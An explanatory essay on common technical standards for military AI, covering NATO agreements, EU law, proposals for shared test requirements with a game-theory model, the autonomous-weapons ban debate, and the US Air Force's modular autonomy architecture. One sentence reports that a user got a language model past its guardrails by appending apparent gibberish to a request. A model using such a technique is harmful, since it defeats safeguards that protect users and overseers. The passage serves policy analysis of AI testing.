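# Common Technical Standards for Military AI: Design, Testing, Security and Redundancy

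## What a technical standard is, and what AI armed forces use

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in sensor images, sort intelligence, plan operations and steer vehicles. Its behaviour comes largely from training data, whereas ordinary software follows rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces buy it from many vendors, and each buyer tests and secures it largely in its own way. One proposal for reducing the danger is for states to agree on common technical standards for how vendors design, test and protect these systems. The proposal would also require redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform a function so that the function survives a single failure.

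A technical standard is a written specification of how something must be built, connected, tested or protected, precise enough that an outsider can check whether a product complies. Many of the things called standards for responsible military AI are too imprecise for such a check. They are principles, directives, laws or contract terms, each with a different purpose.

### One demand in five forms

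Take the demand that a system must be reliable, and let the system be a detector that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video.

NATO's AI strategy, revised in 2024, has six principles, which Mykolas Romeris University's *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* lists as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. An ethical principle commits a government politically but doesn't specify a test. If one vendor's detector missed 5% of vehicles and another's missed 40%, both vendors could claim to honour the reliability principle.

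A policy directive is an order from a government body to its own staff. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has one for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic test and evaluation, before a weapon system with autonomous functions goes into service. Test and evaluation (T&E) means finding out what a system does and whether that is good enough for its mission. The directive assigns this work to particular officials but leaves each programme to set its own pass mark. It does not bind allies' defence ministries.

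A law can bind companies directly. The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" civil systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and companies can be fined if their systems don't, but the Act doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that a requirement found only in law remains a general principle until somebody breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks. They say a duty of robustness, for example, needs test suites, fault models and acceptance criteria.

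A technical standard sets measurable requirements and the conditions under which a system must meet them. With invented numbers, a clause might read, "The detector shall find at least 90% of vehicles of twelve listed types, by daylight, at distances of 500 to 2,000 metres, with at most one false alarm per hundred frames, on at least 3,000 labelled frames that the vendor has never seen." The listed types, the daylight and the distances form the operational envelope, the stated conditions within which the vendor has shown that the system works. Bisconti and Galisai explain that in European standards "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, so replacing "shall" with "should" removes the obligation.

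Vendors usually comply with a standard because a contract clause requires it. The clause requires the detector to meet a specific edition of the standard and lets the buyer withhold payment if it doesn't. It applies to one vendor, one buyer and one product. A ministry can also write its own numerical requirements into the contract, and must do so where no standard exists. The next ministry then sets different numbers, and the vendor has to run a second set of tests.

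### Four kinds of standard, and who writes them

The catalogue of NATO standards in force for August 2026 includes examples of every kind of standard relevant here. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes a copy.

- **Interface standards** fix how parts connect. STANAG 3838 specifies a data bus, the shared wiring over which electronic units exchange messages. (A STANAG is a NATO standardisation agreement.)
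- **Process standards** fix how a supplier works. STANAG 4107 covers quality assurance, and one of the publications under it, AQAP-2210, adds requirements for software.
- **Performance standards** fix what the product must achieve, or how to measure what it achieves. STANAG 2920 sets out how to evaluate and classify body armour against bullets and fragments.
- **Security standards** fix how to protect a thing or the information about it. STANAG 2186 does this for information on explosive ordnance disposal.

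These kinds of standard apply to AI unevenly. Software quality standards already apply in part to neural networks, which are software, but good records of how a vendor built a model do not establish how often the model is wrong. Interface standards carry over easily, because a data bus can carry a model's output as readily as a radar's. Performance standards are the hardest to apply. Body armour has a repeatable test against a defined threat, such as a specific bullet, but nobody has agreed on what most military AI should be tested against.

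Technical standards are written by both military and civil bodies. NATO writes them through groups of national experts, and defence ministries issue their own, such as the American MIL-STD series. The civil bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish jointly on AI, the engineers' association IEEE, and the aerospace bodies SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. NATO also adopts standards written by others. The catalogue lists no NATO text for STANAG 3456, on aircraft electrical power, which refers instead to a European standard, an ISO standard and MIL-STD-704. Other entries adopt documents from IEC, IEEE and SAE. NATO could therefore base an AI agreement on an existing civil standard, if it found one that was good enough, instead of writing its own from nothing.

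A STANAG becomes binding on a state in stages. National experts draft it, each member declares whether it ratifies, with or without reservations, and NATO promulgates the agreement once enough members have ratified. A state that has ratified still has to write the standard into its own regulations and purchasing specifications, but no NATO body can fine it for failing to do so. Vendors don't have to follow the standard until a contract cites it.

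This may be too slow for AI, but the catalogue usually lists the agreement and the technical text separately, and the text can be revised without changing the agreement. The agreement on screw threads for gas-mask filters dates from February 2019, while the current version of its text dates from October 2025. By contrast, NATO's standard underwater explosion test for surface ships is still in its first edition, from February 1976. A test of hulls can reasonably last fifty years, but AI models change through frequent updates and retraining, and the data they process in service drifts away from the data they learned from. For these reasons, Bisconti and Galisai hold that a single evaluation at launch is not enough.

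### Certification and accreditation

Certification is a formal finding that a product meets a standard. Accreditation is an authority's decision to accept the remaining risk and let a particular system operate in a particular setting. The vehicle detector might need only one certificate but separate accreditations for, say, a training range and a headquarters network that carries secret material.

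One country can accept a certificate issued in another. NATO's STANAG 4093 provides for members to accept one another's qualification of electronic components, and STANAG 4107 does the same for government quality assurance. But accreditation is mostly valid only in the country that grants it. Each member state has its own authority for systems that process classified information, so the same software may need several accreditation decisions in a coalition.

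Mykolas Romeris University contrasts NATO's requirements with civil practice, in which a company selling into the EU market shows that it complies with market legislation. A company that wants its system on NATO infrastructure must satisfy a designated authority that the system meets three NATO policies, on information assurance, security and cyber defence. All three policies are classified or restricted, so the university's account of them relies on public summaries and academic literature.

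That secrecy is one reason defence relies on accreditation, because an ordinary commercial laboratory cannot certify a system against a standard it may not read. Another is that the same state buys the system, operates it and bears the risk, and it may have good reason to field an imperfect system in wartime, a judgement that certification does not allow for. The weakness of accreditation is that an authority can accept a risk nobody has measured. Common standards would give that authority some comparable evidence while leaving the decision to it.

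### Four classes of military AI

What that evidence should be depends on what the AI does.

Narrow trained models perform one task, such as target recognition. The input (a video frame) and the possible outputs (a box around a vehicle, or none) are known in advance, so a tester with labelled images can count misses and false alarms. The invented clause above suits these models well.

It suits decision-support systems badly, because these gather reports, rank threats or propose courses of action and leave the decision to a person. Bisconti and Galisai give the civil example of a model that predicts equipment failure. The model has little direct effect. The risk comes from how operators read its estimates, how maintenance schedules adapt, and how false alarms affect trust. The same holds, with more at stake, in a headquarters that selects targets. The same software carries different risks when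 an officer approves a ranked list in ten seconds than when the officer spends an hour on it. A standard for these systems therefore has to cover the display, the time allowed for review and the record of who overrode what, as well as the accuracy of the ranking.

Autonomous platforms are drones, ground vehicles and vessels that carry out some or all of a mission without continuous human control. Each action changes what the sensors pick up next, so small errors can accumulate, which a test on still images will not reveal. A standard for these platforms has to cover the whole vehicle, including what happens when the radio link or satellite navigation drops out.

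Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. They are usually built by commercial laboratories, and the Pentagon gets them through agreements with those companies. Armed forces increasingly use them through software agents, which are programs that let a model take a series of steps such as searching files, running code or sending messages. These agents have no fixed list of inputs, and their outputs include actions. Bisconti and Galisai note that harmful behaviour in generative systems can arise from the interaction of prompts and tools, which makes any single score unreliable. They call for groups of related tests and for red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately attack the system. They concede that it is inherently difficult to write these tests and exercises so that two independent laboratories get similar results.

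The classes overlap in practice. A drone may carry a narrow detector, fly itself, and get its task from a decision-support system that uses a frontier model.

Bisconti and Galisai think a general standard can require risk management, documentation, robustness tests and human oversight for every kind of AI, but cannot set thresholds for every use. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They therefore propose a general standard that defines the methods and a profile for each field that sets the thresholds. Their examples are civil and they report no trial of the scheme, but the central point also applies to military AI. A detector that misses one object in ten may be good enough for sorting archive footage, but not for checking for people in front of a mine-clearing vehicle.

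### What existing AI standards cover

The EU has gone furthest in linking law to AI standards, but Article 2(3) of its AI Act excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity.

The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard that supports given provisions of the law. Once the Commission cites the finished text in the Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised" standard, and the authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the matching legal requirement. This "presumption of conformity" does not apply to a purely military system, which has no such requirement to meet. A defence ministry may still make the same standard binding on a vendor by citing it in a contract.

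The word "exclusively" in that article means that a vendor selling one surveillance product to both an army and a city police force has to comply for the police version. Mykolas Romeris University counts six cumulative layers of rules for a dual-use system (one with both civil and military customers) that enters a NATO environment: EU data protection, cybersecurity and AI law, then NATO information assurance, operational security and certification standards. The AI Act layer does not apply to a system built and used only for defence. The EU has also given dual-use vendors more time to prepare by postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

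With EU law ruled out, NATO is the natural place to look for a binding military standard. No title in its August 2026 catalogue, from the start to STANAG 4175 (a tactical data system standard), mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. Some standards cover related subjects. STANAG 1454 (2005) concerns "expert algorithms" for mine countermeasures, STANAG 4162 a process for combining identification data, and STANAG 2668, new in April 2026, the teaming of crewed helicopters with unmanned aircraft. The catalogue also lists a 1992 guide to human factors in deciding what to automate aboard ships and a standard for the programming language Ada.

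The catalogue shows only that AI has no entry under its own name across a long run of standards for ammunition, fuel, aircraft, medicine and ships. NATO may still have an AI standard, because the numbering runs well past 4175 and a document can govern AI without naming it in the title. STANAG 5636, for example, covers making data mean the same thing across systems, which bears directly on AI. NATO also began work on an AI certification standard in 2023.

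*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper from the EU's European Defence Agency, is the fullest attempt to list the technical standards that defence could use. It is not binding and is meant as "food for thought" for defence ministries and industry. Its sixteen authors include staff of the Italian and Romanian defence ministries and of four future vendors, Airbus, Thales, MBDA and Indra.

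The European Defence Agency's annex lists 56 standards relevant to trustworthy AI in defence, all from civil bodies. Most are ISO/IEC documents on AI terminology, data quality, risk management, bias or robustness. Others come from industries with a long safety record: ISO 26262 for road vehicles, EN 50129 for railway signalling, and SAE's ARP 4754B for aircraft development. None is a NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG). In May 2025, 28 of the 56 were still in draft, under development or awaiting publication, including the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard for AI in aviation. Some will have appeared since.

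The white paper's fourteen recommendations include a plan for managing AI standards for defence, an evaluation framework for generative AI in defence applications, and requirements for test infrastructure. The European Defence Agency made these recommendations in 2025, so its member states probably did not have these measures yet.

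## The argument for common requirements, premise by premise

A common requirement is one that several states, services or vendors must meet in the same form. Analysts have asked for common requirements on military AI since at least 2021, but they disagree about who should share them and why.

### Who has proposed them

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, wanted to start with allies. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, recommended that the United States and its allies develop "standards of practice" for building, testing and using AI-enabled weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed international standards for what counts as effective testing and evaluation of military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for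 a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They conceded that nobody could enforce or verify such standards, but expected them to serve as a focal point for like-minded states. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) urged Washington to bring its closest allies into the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI, a political text that contains no measurable technical requirements.

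*Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) argues that governments should build AI assurance, meaning confidence that a system behaves as it should, through existing standards bodies. Its main candidate is SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, whose standards already cover how to assess machine-learning performance and data quality. The proposal depends on the claim that testers can often adapt a method from one use to another, because neural networks have a similar structure whether they read medical scans or intelligence photographs. A state could therefore publish how it tests without publishing the data and engineering that make its system good, much as AI companies release safety research but guard their training data. The choice of body also matters. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes internet protocols by open consensus, while the International Telecommunication Union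 is a body of states, and Wallin and Reddie warn that giving each country one vote could change the priorities considerably.

SC 42 could agree on test methods, but the thresholds for weapons would have to come from elsewhere, because the subcommittee writes standards for civil industry and has no authority over armed forces.

Experts from rival states have also agreed on common practices for testing military AI. A group of Americans, Chinese, Indians and Europeans finished a white paper in December 2024 after nearly two years of talks, and CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists the group's 22 practices. The practices include analysing hazards again before a system moves to a new operational context and identifying in advance which errors would be catastrophic. On redundancy, the group asked for tests of "rollback/failsafe modes". The participants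 were academics and former officials, so the paper does not bind any government.

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* offers a method for ranking the causes of AI-powered crises and includes replies from one American and two Chinese scholars. The American, Colin Kahl, suggests that Washington and Beijing exchange testing principles and documents describing their testing processes, but not code. Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to converge on technical standards for classifying risk, for transparency and for how people and machines interact.

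None of these proposals sets a pass mark, so none is yet a technical standard. They are proposals for somebody to write one.

### Three reasons for sharing a standard

Allies have to fight together. If one army's drone finds a target for another army's artillery, the two systems must exchange data, and the gunners need reason to trust a detector their own army didn't buy. Only the allies have to adopt a standard for this, and they can keep it secret.

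Buyers need to compare products. A ministry choosing between two detectors learns little if each vendor reports accuracy on its own images. The ministry can solve this problem alone by running the same test on every bidder's detector. Other ministries can then save money by accepting the results.

Rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents that could start a war. To serve that interest, each side has to know what standard the other is following, because a secret standard can't reassure the other side.

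People often treat these reasons as one, although a standard that serves one can work against another. Better data links between allies make their forces more effective, but don't reassure their adversaries. Better testing makes a rival's weapons more reliable. CNAS calls this the most significant downside of international test and evaluation standards, and leaves open whether a reliable enemy weapon is worse than an accident-prone one.

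States have shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the 1970s the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. NSCAI mentions this case and says it is unclear whether AI has an equivalent, a technology that would make accidental escalation less likely without making the weapon much better. Wallin and Reddie's separation of safety from capability faces the same difficulty, because a test that shows why a missile mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher helps the missile's owner make it both safer and more effective.

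The case for sharing standards with rivals is the most ambitious, and it has five premises:

1. Military AI fails in ways its users do not foresee.
2. The harm falls on others besides the state that fielded it.
3. Competition leads states to test too little.
4. A common requirement changes that.
5. Such a requirement can be written and checked.

Allies and buyers can mostly do without the middle three.

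### Military AI fails in ways its users do not foresee

Engineers can usually picture how conventional software will behave and plan tests around that. But Wallin and Reddie explain that testers find it hard to predict a trained model's corner cases, which are new situations in which it behaves unexpectedly. In one of their examples, a user gets a language model past its guardrails by adding a string of apparent gibberish to a request. Armed forces also have little training data for some of the events that matter most, such as the nuclear attacks an early-warning system must detect.

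*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites two official reviews that support the premise. In 2017 the JASON group, which advises the Pentagon on science, doubted whether engineers could validate deep neural networks the way they validate other software. In 2019 the RAND Corporation found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and performed well. Both reviews predate today's models, so they can't establish how these models fail. But the experts who agreed on the 22 practices in 2024 still listed unpredictability in operation among the features of AI that complicate testing.

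The best objection is that people also fail in unforeseen ways. NSCAI cites a study of the war in Afghanistan in which about half of the civilian casualty incidents caused by US forces came from misidentified targets. A detector that fails in strange ways might still cause fewer civilian deaths than tired soldiers do. That is a good reason for a standard to compare the system with the crew it replaces, but it doesn't refute the premise, because a system can be better on average and still fail where its commander doesn't expect it to.

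### The harm falls on others

Wallin and Reddie use three past incidents, none caused by AI, to show the kind of close call that AI in targeting and early warning might make more common. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed near Mian Channu in Pakistan. India called the launch an accident and nobody was hurt, but Wallin and Reddie recall fears that Pakistan would respond in kind. Later that year a missile exploded in the Polish village of Przewodów. In 1983 a false alarm warned of five American missiles, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided to ignore it.

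In a scenario CNAS describes, an autonomous craft in contested waters keeps following its programming after the political situation has changed, and nobody can recall it if it loses its radio link. If it then fires, the other side cannot tell whether a government ordered the shot.

However, most military accidents hurt the force that has them. Scharre reports that over 5,000 US servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, most of them inside the United States. A maintenance model that grounds a healthy aircraft harms the aircraft's owner, who already has a strong reason to fix the model. So the premise holds for armed platforms near foreign forces, for targeting and for early warning, and a requirement between rivals should probably cover little else. The level of risk is unknown even for these systems. Sisson finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability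 of any category of AI-powered crisis.

### Competition leads states to test too little

Scharre argues for this premise but rejects the phrase "AI arms race". He uses Michael Wallace's definition, under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10% a year, and sometimes by 20 to 25%, compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5%. He cites an estimate that the US spent $5 billion on defence AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is now six years old, but his concern doesn't depend on it.

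Scharre thinks that states face a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. A government that expects its enemy to field a new AI system soon may cut its own tests short to field one first. The enemy, seeing this, has the same reason to hurry. Scharre calls the result a "race to the bottom" on safety, and it can happen even when budgets stay flat.

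Scharre's main example of cut testing is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect called vortex ring state. The same effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. Scharre also cites the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight even though the programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

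These cases are good evidence that armed forces test too little, but they only weakly support the claim that competition with rivals is the reason. The V-22's programme manager blamed a funding deadline. When a budget cycle creates the pressure, the remedy is a domestic test authority that can refuse approval, and an agreement with a foreign government adds nothing. Poison gas in the First World War fits the premise better, since fear of French work on gas contributed to Germany's interest in it, but CNAS says only that competition "may have" sped up its introduction.

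The best objection is that armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, since failures in combat lose battles. Scharre grants that military specifications often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent. NSCAI went further and judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure its AI weapons are safe and reliable.

Scharre answers that armed forces also treat accidents as a normal part of preparing for war. They can't properly weigh the risk of accidents with a new technology, because nobody knows its accident rate until it has been tested. The incentive to test is probably strong in peacetime and much weaker when a war is under way or looks close. The premise holds if competition shortens testing at the moments when an accident would do the most damage, even if it doesn't make states reckless.

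### A common requirement changes that

Whether a shared standard would help depends on what each state gains by ignoring it. Suppose two states each choose between testing a new weapon fully and fielding it early, with invented numbers for the payoffs. If both test, each gets 3. If one fields early while the other tests, the early state gets 4 for its head start and the tester gets −1. If both field early, each gets 1. Under-tested weapons have more accidents, so any state that fields early also loses L, the expected loss from accidents. State A's score comes first in each cell.

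| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 − L |
| **A fields early** | 4 − L, −1 | 1 − L, 1 − L |

Let L be 0.5. If B tests, A gets 3.5 by fielding early and 3 by testing. If B fields early, A gets 0.5 by doing the same and −1 by testing. Fielding early is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both field early and get 0.5 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merely signing a standard doesn't solve it, because each state still gains by breaking the agreement, so the standard needs enforcement. A penalty for fielding early works like a larger L. A penalty above 0.5 makes testing the better choice against a state that tests, and a penalty above 1.5 makes it the better choice whatever the other state does.

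With L at 1.5, a state gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by fielding early if the other state tests. If the other state fields early, testing still gives −1 and fielding early gives −0.5. Each state now does best by copying the other, which makes this an assurance game. Both can settle on testing, for 3 each, or on fielding early, for −0.5 each, and mutual reassurance is enough to get them both to test.

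The scores determine how much reassurance each side needs. If A thinks B will test with probability p, A's average score is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, from testing and 4p + (1 − p) − L, or 1 + 3p − L, from fielding early. Testing is better when p is greater than 2 − L. A must therefore be more than 50% sure that B will test if L is 1.5, and more than 80% sure if L is 1.2.

When L is 2.5, a state that fields early gets 1.5 if the other state tests and −1.5 if the other also fields early. A state that tests gets 3 and −1 in the same two cases. Testing is the best choice whatever the other state does, so the states need no agreement. In this case, those who trust armed forces to look after their own interests are right.

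L includes only the losses of the state that fields early, which is why harm to others matters so much to the argument. Suppose accidents cause total losses of 2.5, but other countries bear four-fifths of that. The state that fields early then has an L of only 0.5, so it skips tests that it would have run if it bore all the losses.

Two states may also have different values of L. NSCAI describes Russia as historically willing to deploy risky and under-tested weapons, which suggests a low L. Suppose one state has an L of 0.5 and its rival has an L of 1.5. The first fields early whatever the second does. The second would test if the first did, but because the first fields early, the second does too, since −0.5 is better than −1.

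The game can also include the fear of making enemy weapons more reliable, by subtracting a further amount D from a state's score whenever its rival tests. The subtraction changes neither state's best choice, but it reduces what each gains if both test instead of both fielding early, from 2 + L to 2 + L − D. At L = 0.5, the gain is zero when D is 2.5, and both states are better off without the standard if D is larger.

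NSCAI's chapter mentions a "classic prisoner's dilemma" when recommending pledges that only humans will authorise the use of nuclear weapons. NSCAI expects a country that is confident of the others' restraint to have less incentive to build risky systems of its own. That confidence is enough to secure restraint only in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma a country still gains by cheating on partners it trusts, and NSCAI concedes that nobody could verify the pledges. CNAS compares a state that announces rules for how its autonomous craft behave to a driver who announces that he'll keep to the right. Testing differs from this case because a state can gain by skipping tests if L is below 1, while a driver gains nothing by switching sides.

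Nobody has measured L for any military AI system, so nobody can be certain which game real states are playing. States act on the losses they expect, and Scharre warns that institutions distort their own view of risk. If governments underestimate L, a common requirement could work without penalties, because reports of real accidents could raise their estimates and make testing look worthwhile. Wallin and Reddie suggest a system for sharing information about incidents, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for nuclear emergencies. They point out that different AI systems have been found to share vulnerabilities, so one state's report could warn the others.

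A common requirement can also strengthen the position of testers inside a ministry. CNAS notes that officials who want more caution can point to a published commitment when they argue with colleagues. The benefit is modest, but it would help in a case like the V-22, where the pressure was domestic.

The best objection to the premise is that states abandon commitments when they gain an advantage by breaking them. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare set rules for attacking merchant ships. A submarine could obey them only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A testing standard would face similar pressure in a war, when the delay it causes would do the most harm. It is therefore most likely to succeed in peacetime, and with states that have a lot to lose from their own accidents.

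### Such a requirement can be written and checked

The 22 practices are the best evidence that people from rival states can agree on a text, but the wording is too loose for a technical standard. One practice, for example, asks for test data from conditions "as close as possible" to those the system will meet in operation.

Wallin and Reddie call the underlying difficulty the specification problem. Goals such as fairness or compliance with international law have no agreed mathematical definition from which to write precise rules. Carnegie Council's (2024) report on a military AI summit quotes James Black of RAND Europe as saying that the field was still finding problems and not yet solving them. The specification problem is a weaker objection for narrow detectors than for software agents.

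How easily compliance can be checked depends on who is checking. A buyer can run the test itself and withhold payment. An ally can send observers or accept a certificate. A rival usually can do none of this. NSCAI concluded that inspectors would need short-notice access to a weapon's code to establish whether it is autonomous, which states are unlikely to allow. Kahl adds that a drone with AI software looks much like one without it. CNAS sees a partial way around the problem, because a rival can watch how an autonomous vessel behaves even if it can't read the program. That works for a rule such as "do not fire first", but a rival can learn little from watching a vessel on patrol about how many tests it went through.

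The premise therefore holds well for buyers, fairly well for allies and poorly for rivals. How much its weakness for rivals matters depends on L. In a prisoner's dilemma, the arrangement fails if nobody can detect cheating. In an assurance game, a state needs only enough evidence to think its rival is probably testing, and shared documents or observed trials might provide that.

### Whether standards legitimise weapons that should be banned

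Someone could accept all five premises and still oppose technical standards for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Certifying that such a weapon meets the standards might make it look like a solved engineering problem. Governments that had agreed on how to test it would then have less reason to prohibit it.

NSCAI's own position gives this worry some basis. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports that when critics say autonomous weapons can't be trusted to obey the law of war, the commission answers that "properly designed and tested" ones can. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* notes that the commission opposes a treaty but recommends international standards of practice. The commission also wanted Washington to use its talks with allies about standards to warn them that joining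 a ban could harm military cooperation. Standards can also displace a ban unintentionally. In several sessions at the summit Carnegie Council covered, participants were urged to move away from the debate on autonomous weapons and towards rigorous testing.

States are still negotiating over a ban. At a UN-backed conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Advocates blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for resisting stronger language. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave government experts two years to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. A technical standard issued during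 those two years could give reluctant governments an excuse to settle for less than a ban.

One reply is that the main advocates of a ban don't want to ban all autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit those that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes a similar position held by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which wants to ban weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control and restrict others. Governments would need tests to apply such rules. For a ban on unpredictable weapons, someone would have to specify how to measure predictability, and a weapon that no test can show to be predictable would then fall under the ban.

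Most military AI also falls outside the dispute. Nobody is proposing to ban software that sorts intelligence reports or predicts when an engine will fail, and those systems need standards whatever the outcome in Geneva. Autonomous weapons also need standards in the meantime, because the conference's decision doesn't stop any state from fielding them before 2028.

These replies don't answer the moral objection to machines that kill people. Someone who thinks it wrong to let a machine choose a human target will still think so even if the machine identifies targets correctly 99% of the time. A technical standard can at least leave the question open by stating that passing does not show that a weapon is lawful, and by excluding weapons that target people until governments have decided whether to allow them.

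## Common interfaces and replaceable suppliers

Armed forces were standardising equipment long before they bought AI. They usually specify only the interfaces between parts and leave each part's internal design to its vendor. NATO's STANAG 4694, for example, specifies a rifle accessory rail that lets a soldier fit one company's sight to another company's weapon, while each company remains free to design its own optics.

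A software interface needs a more detailed specification than a rail does. If one program sends another a command to turn to heading 270, both must measure headings from the same north, and their makers must agree how soon a reply is due and what happens if none comes. A reference architecture is a published design that collects such agreements. It defines a system's parts and the interfaces between them, so that a buyer can replace one vendor's part with another's.

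### How the US Air Force separates an aircraft from its software

The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the service is developing, separately from the aircraft, the software that flies the missions. The government owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the design that makes this possible.

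Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* describes how A-GRA divides the software into two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and is closely tied to one airframe. Mission autonomy does the work of a pilot. When a human gives a basic direction, such as to take off, the mission software determines what the aircraft should do and sends commands across a standard interface to the flight software, which carries them out. Only this exchange has to follow the common format, so a vendor can update its mission software often without anyone having to reassess whether the aircraft is safe to fly.

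The standard also saves work. Without it, connecting six vendors' software to two aircraft would take separate code for each of the twelve pairs, whereas with it, each of the eight products has to meet the specification once. With ten aircraft, there would be sixty pairs but only sixteen products. Each pair that the Air Force plans to fly still needs testing.

The best-documented swap of one vendor's software for another's took place on 24 February 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril then switched to its own program, Lattice, which repeated the tests before the aircraft landed. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* lists a similar flight by Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ aircraft,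 in which Hivemind flew a combat air patrol and target engagement manoeuvres before the aircraft switched back to Northrop's own Prism software.

These exchanges were planned, and an emergency replacement in wartime would be much harder. One of the two programs on each flight was the aircraft maker's own, and the Air Force compared this stage of its trials to teaching a student pilot to stay in the assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. In a release quoted in Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026), the Air Force claimed that the architecture shows mission software "can be decoupled from specific vehicle hardware". But it had paired each software vendor with one prototype for flight tests. Shield AI's Ben Bradley told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his company flew the other prototype in simulation.

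Open Arsenal advertises moving software between aircraft in "hours rather than months", while Bradley says integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks. His company has an incentive to give a short estimate, so weeks is probably the more realistic figure for an aircraft the software has never flown.

The architecture has already let a latecomer compete. In February the Air Force wasn't considering Anduril's Lattice software for Increment 1, the first batch of aircraft. In June it put six vendors in a six-year contract pool and gave production options to Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. GovConWire reports that the Air Force can buy a licence from any of the six during the contract and plans two six-month rounds of competition before picking a primary supplier by summer 2027.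 The programme's head said on 28 September that the choice was getting close, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

That choice could weaken the scheme. Once one company is the primary supplier, the other five have less reason to keep their software current for an aircraft that rarely uses it. The airframes are even harder to replace. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force doesn't intend to reopen Increment 1 to the three companies that lost the hardware competition. But the Air Force does have two types of aircraft, so it can fly one while the other is grounded. A General Atomics prototype crashed earlier in 2026, and a month-long grounding followed.

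### SAPIENT, STANAG 4586 and the American open-systems law

A-GRA covers one connection inside one aircraft. The British defence laboratory Dstl developed SAPIENT, which Britain uses against drones. It connects sensors to a fusion program, which merges their reports into one picture and can direct a sensor to look again. Each radar or camera runs its own detection software and sends the fusion program a short message with an object's location, its probable type and a confidence level. A buyer can add a new company's radar without rewriting the fusion program.

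The British standards body BSI publishes the SAPIENT interface, and NATO has tried it in counter-drone exercises. It is unclear whether SAPIENT is a NATO standardization agreement (STANAG). The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's August 2026 catalogue has no entry by that name among STANAGs 4580 to 5527. NATO may list it under a higher number or another title, or treat it as a recommendation, which members don't have to ratify.

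STANAG 4586 defines the interface between a drone and its control station, so that one ally's operators can use another ally's aircraft. Its fourth edition, issued in April 2017, is still in force, and NATO issued criteria for testing conformance on the same day. But the agreement doesn't divide the software on board into flight and mission layers, so an army could follow it fully and still have to buy a drone and its autonomy software from the same company.

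In 2016 Congress required major weapon programmes starting from 2019 to use a "modular open system approach" to the maximum extent practicable, but the law does not specify which interfaces to use. In such a design, the main parts connect through interfaces that follow widely supported standards, where suitable ones exist. Two programmes can comply with the law but choose different standards, leaving them unable to connect to each other. A programme manager may also reject the approach as impracticable. A-GRA is one way to meet the requirement, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presented it in February 2026 as an example of the modular approach.

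### What an interface standard does not ensure

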